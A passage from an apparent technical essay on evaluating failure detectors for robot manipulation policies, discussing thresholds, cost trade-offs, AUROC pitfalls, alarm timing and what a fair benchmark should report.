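| logpZO | 70% | 58% | 0.64 | 50% | 18% | 41 |
| FIPER, separate threshold at each step | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 48% | 6% | 46 |

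FIPER has the higher balanced accuracy with separate thresholds, but it then completes 15 fewer tasks than with a constant one. Whether that is worth it depends on what a failure costs. Gaus and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes

$$C_{\text{err}} \times \text{risk} \times \text{coverage} + C_{\text{def}} \times (1 - \text{coverage}),$$

where $C_{\text{err}}$ is the cost of an error and $C_{\text{def}}$ the cost of deferring. The detector in the example prevents 21 failures by stopping 35 rollouts, so it pays for itself if a failure costs more than 1.7 times as much as a stop. If the policy improves to a 95% success rate and the detection rates stay the same, the detector prevents 3.5 failures per 100 rollouts by stopping 22.5. A failure must then cost 6.4 times as much as a stop. A detector can become a nuisance just because the policy got better.

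AUROC has a different problem, which is that two scores with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of the failures at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose one score ranks half of the failures as riskier than every success and places the other half at random among the successes. A second score ranks half of the successes as less risky than every failure and mixes the other half at random with the failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the robot can tolerate almost no false alarms, the first score catches half of the failures and the second catches almost none.

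### An alarm can be correct and too late

Balanced accuracy gives full credit even for an alarm one second before the time limit, so Römer and colleagues also report a time-weighted version, in which an alarm halfway to the limit earns half credit. VFD leads RND by 0.72 to 0.62 in ordinary balanced accuracy, but only by 0.60 to 0.58 with time weighting. RND probably alarms earlier because many of the altered scenes look unfamiliar from the first image.

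Seligmann and colleagues compute a penalized detection time, which averages the time to an alarm across all precision levels and counts a missed failure as the full length of the rollout. For X-VLA on the cup task, STAC had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the Diff-DAgger loss (0.98 against 0.91) but a longer penalized detection time (0.42 of the rollout against 0.27).

Neither measure records what the robot did before the alarm. If an arm breaks a glass a fifth of the way through a run and the alarm sounds a tenth of a run later, both measures count this as an early detection. Seligmann and colleagues avoid labeling the moment of failure because it takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a policy can retry. That is reasonable for a missed grasp, but less persuasive for a spill, a broken object or excessive force, which an observer or a sensor can usually time. If 8 of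 the 21 caught failures in the example had done their damage before the alarm, the detector prevented harm in 13 of 30 cases, not 21.

### What a fair test would report

Keller and colleagues recommend comparing scores with a count of demonstrations, separating results within tasks from results across them, repeating runs from the same start, and including changes known to affect success. Those recommendations would fix most of the problems with LIBERO-10. For a gate on a working robot, a test should also report:

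- Results for several policies on identical rollouts, with the failure rate for each task. STAC would have looked excellent or hopeless depending on which policy its testers chose.
- Coverage, selective risk and completed tasks at a threshold fixed beforehand, along with the number of calibration rollouts and how much the results change when others replace them.
- The performance of a detector that uses only elapsed time, and of one that uses only the task's past failure rate.
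- The samples and computing time each score used per decision, and any tuning or changes to the baselines.
- The share of harmful failures in which the alarm came before the harm, and how often the person or policy that took over finished the task.
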